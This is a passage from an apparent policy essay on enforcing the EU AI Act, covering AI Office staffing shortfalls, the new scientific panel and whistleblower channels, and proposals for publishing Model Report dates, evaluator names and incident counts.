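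*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement. That requires staff who can find mistakes in reports written by some of the best-paid engineers in the world. In 2025, the code's chairs and vice-chairs praised the AI Office's staff but called for many more. They wanted 100 people in its safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They also recommended much higher pay, faster hiring and a team to follow the latest research.

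Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has since gained a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and confidential tools for complaints and whistleblowers. The chairs had asked for a whistleblower channel, which could be especially valuable because an employee may know about a test that the company left out of its report. Part-time advisers are less help than full-time staff, though, and Virkkunen's remarks suggest that in November the AI Office was still struggling to keep track of incidents.

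The AI Office could earn more confidence without publishing secrets. It could release the date it received each Model Report, the names of the outside evaluators and the number of incidents companies reported. It could also let members of the scientific panel compare a company's public summary with the full report and say publicly whether the summary was fair.
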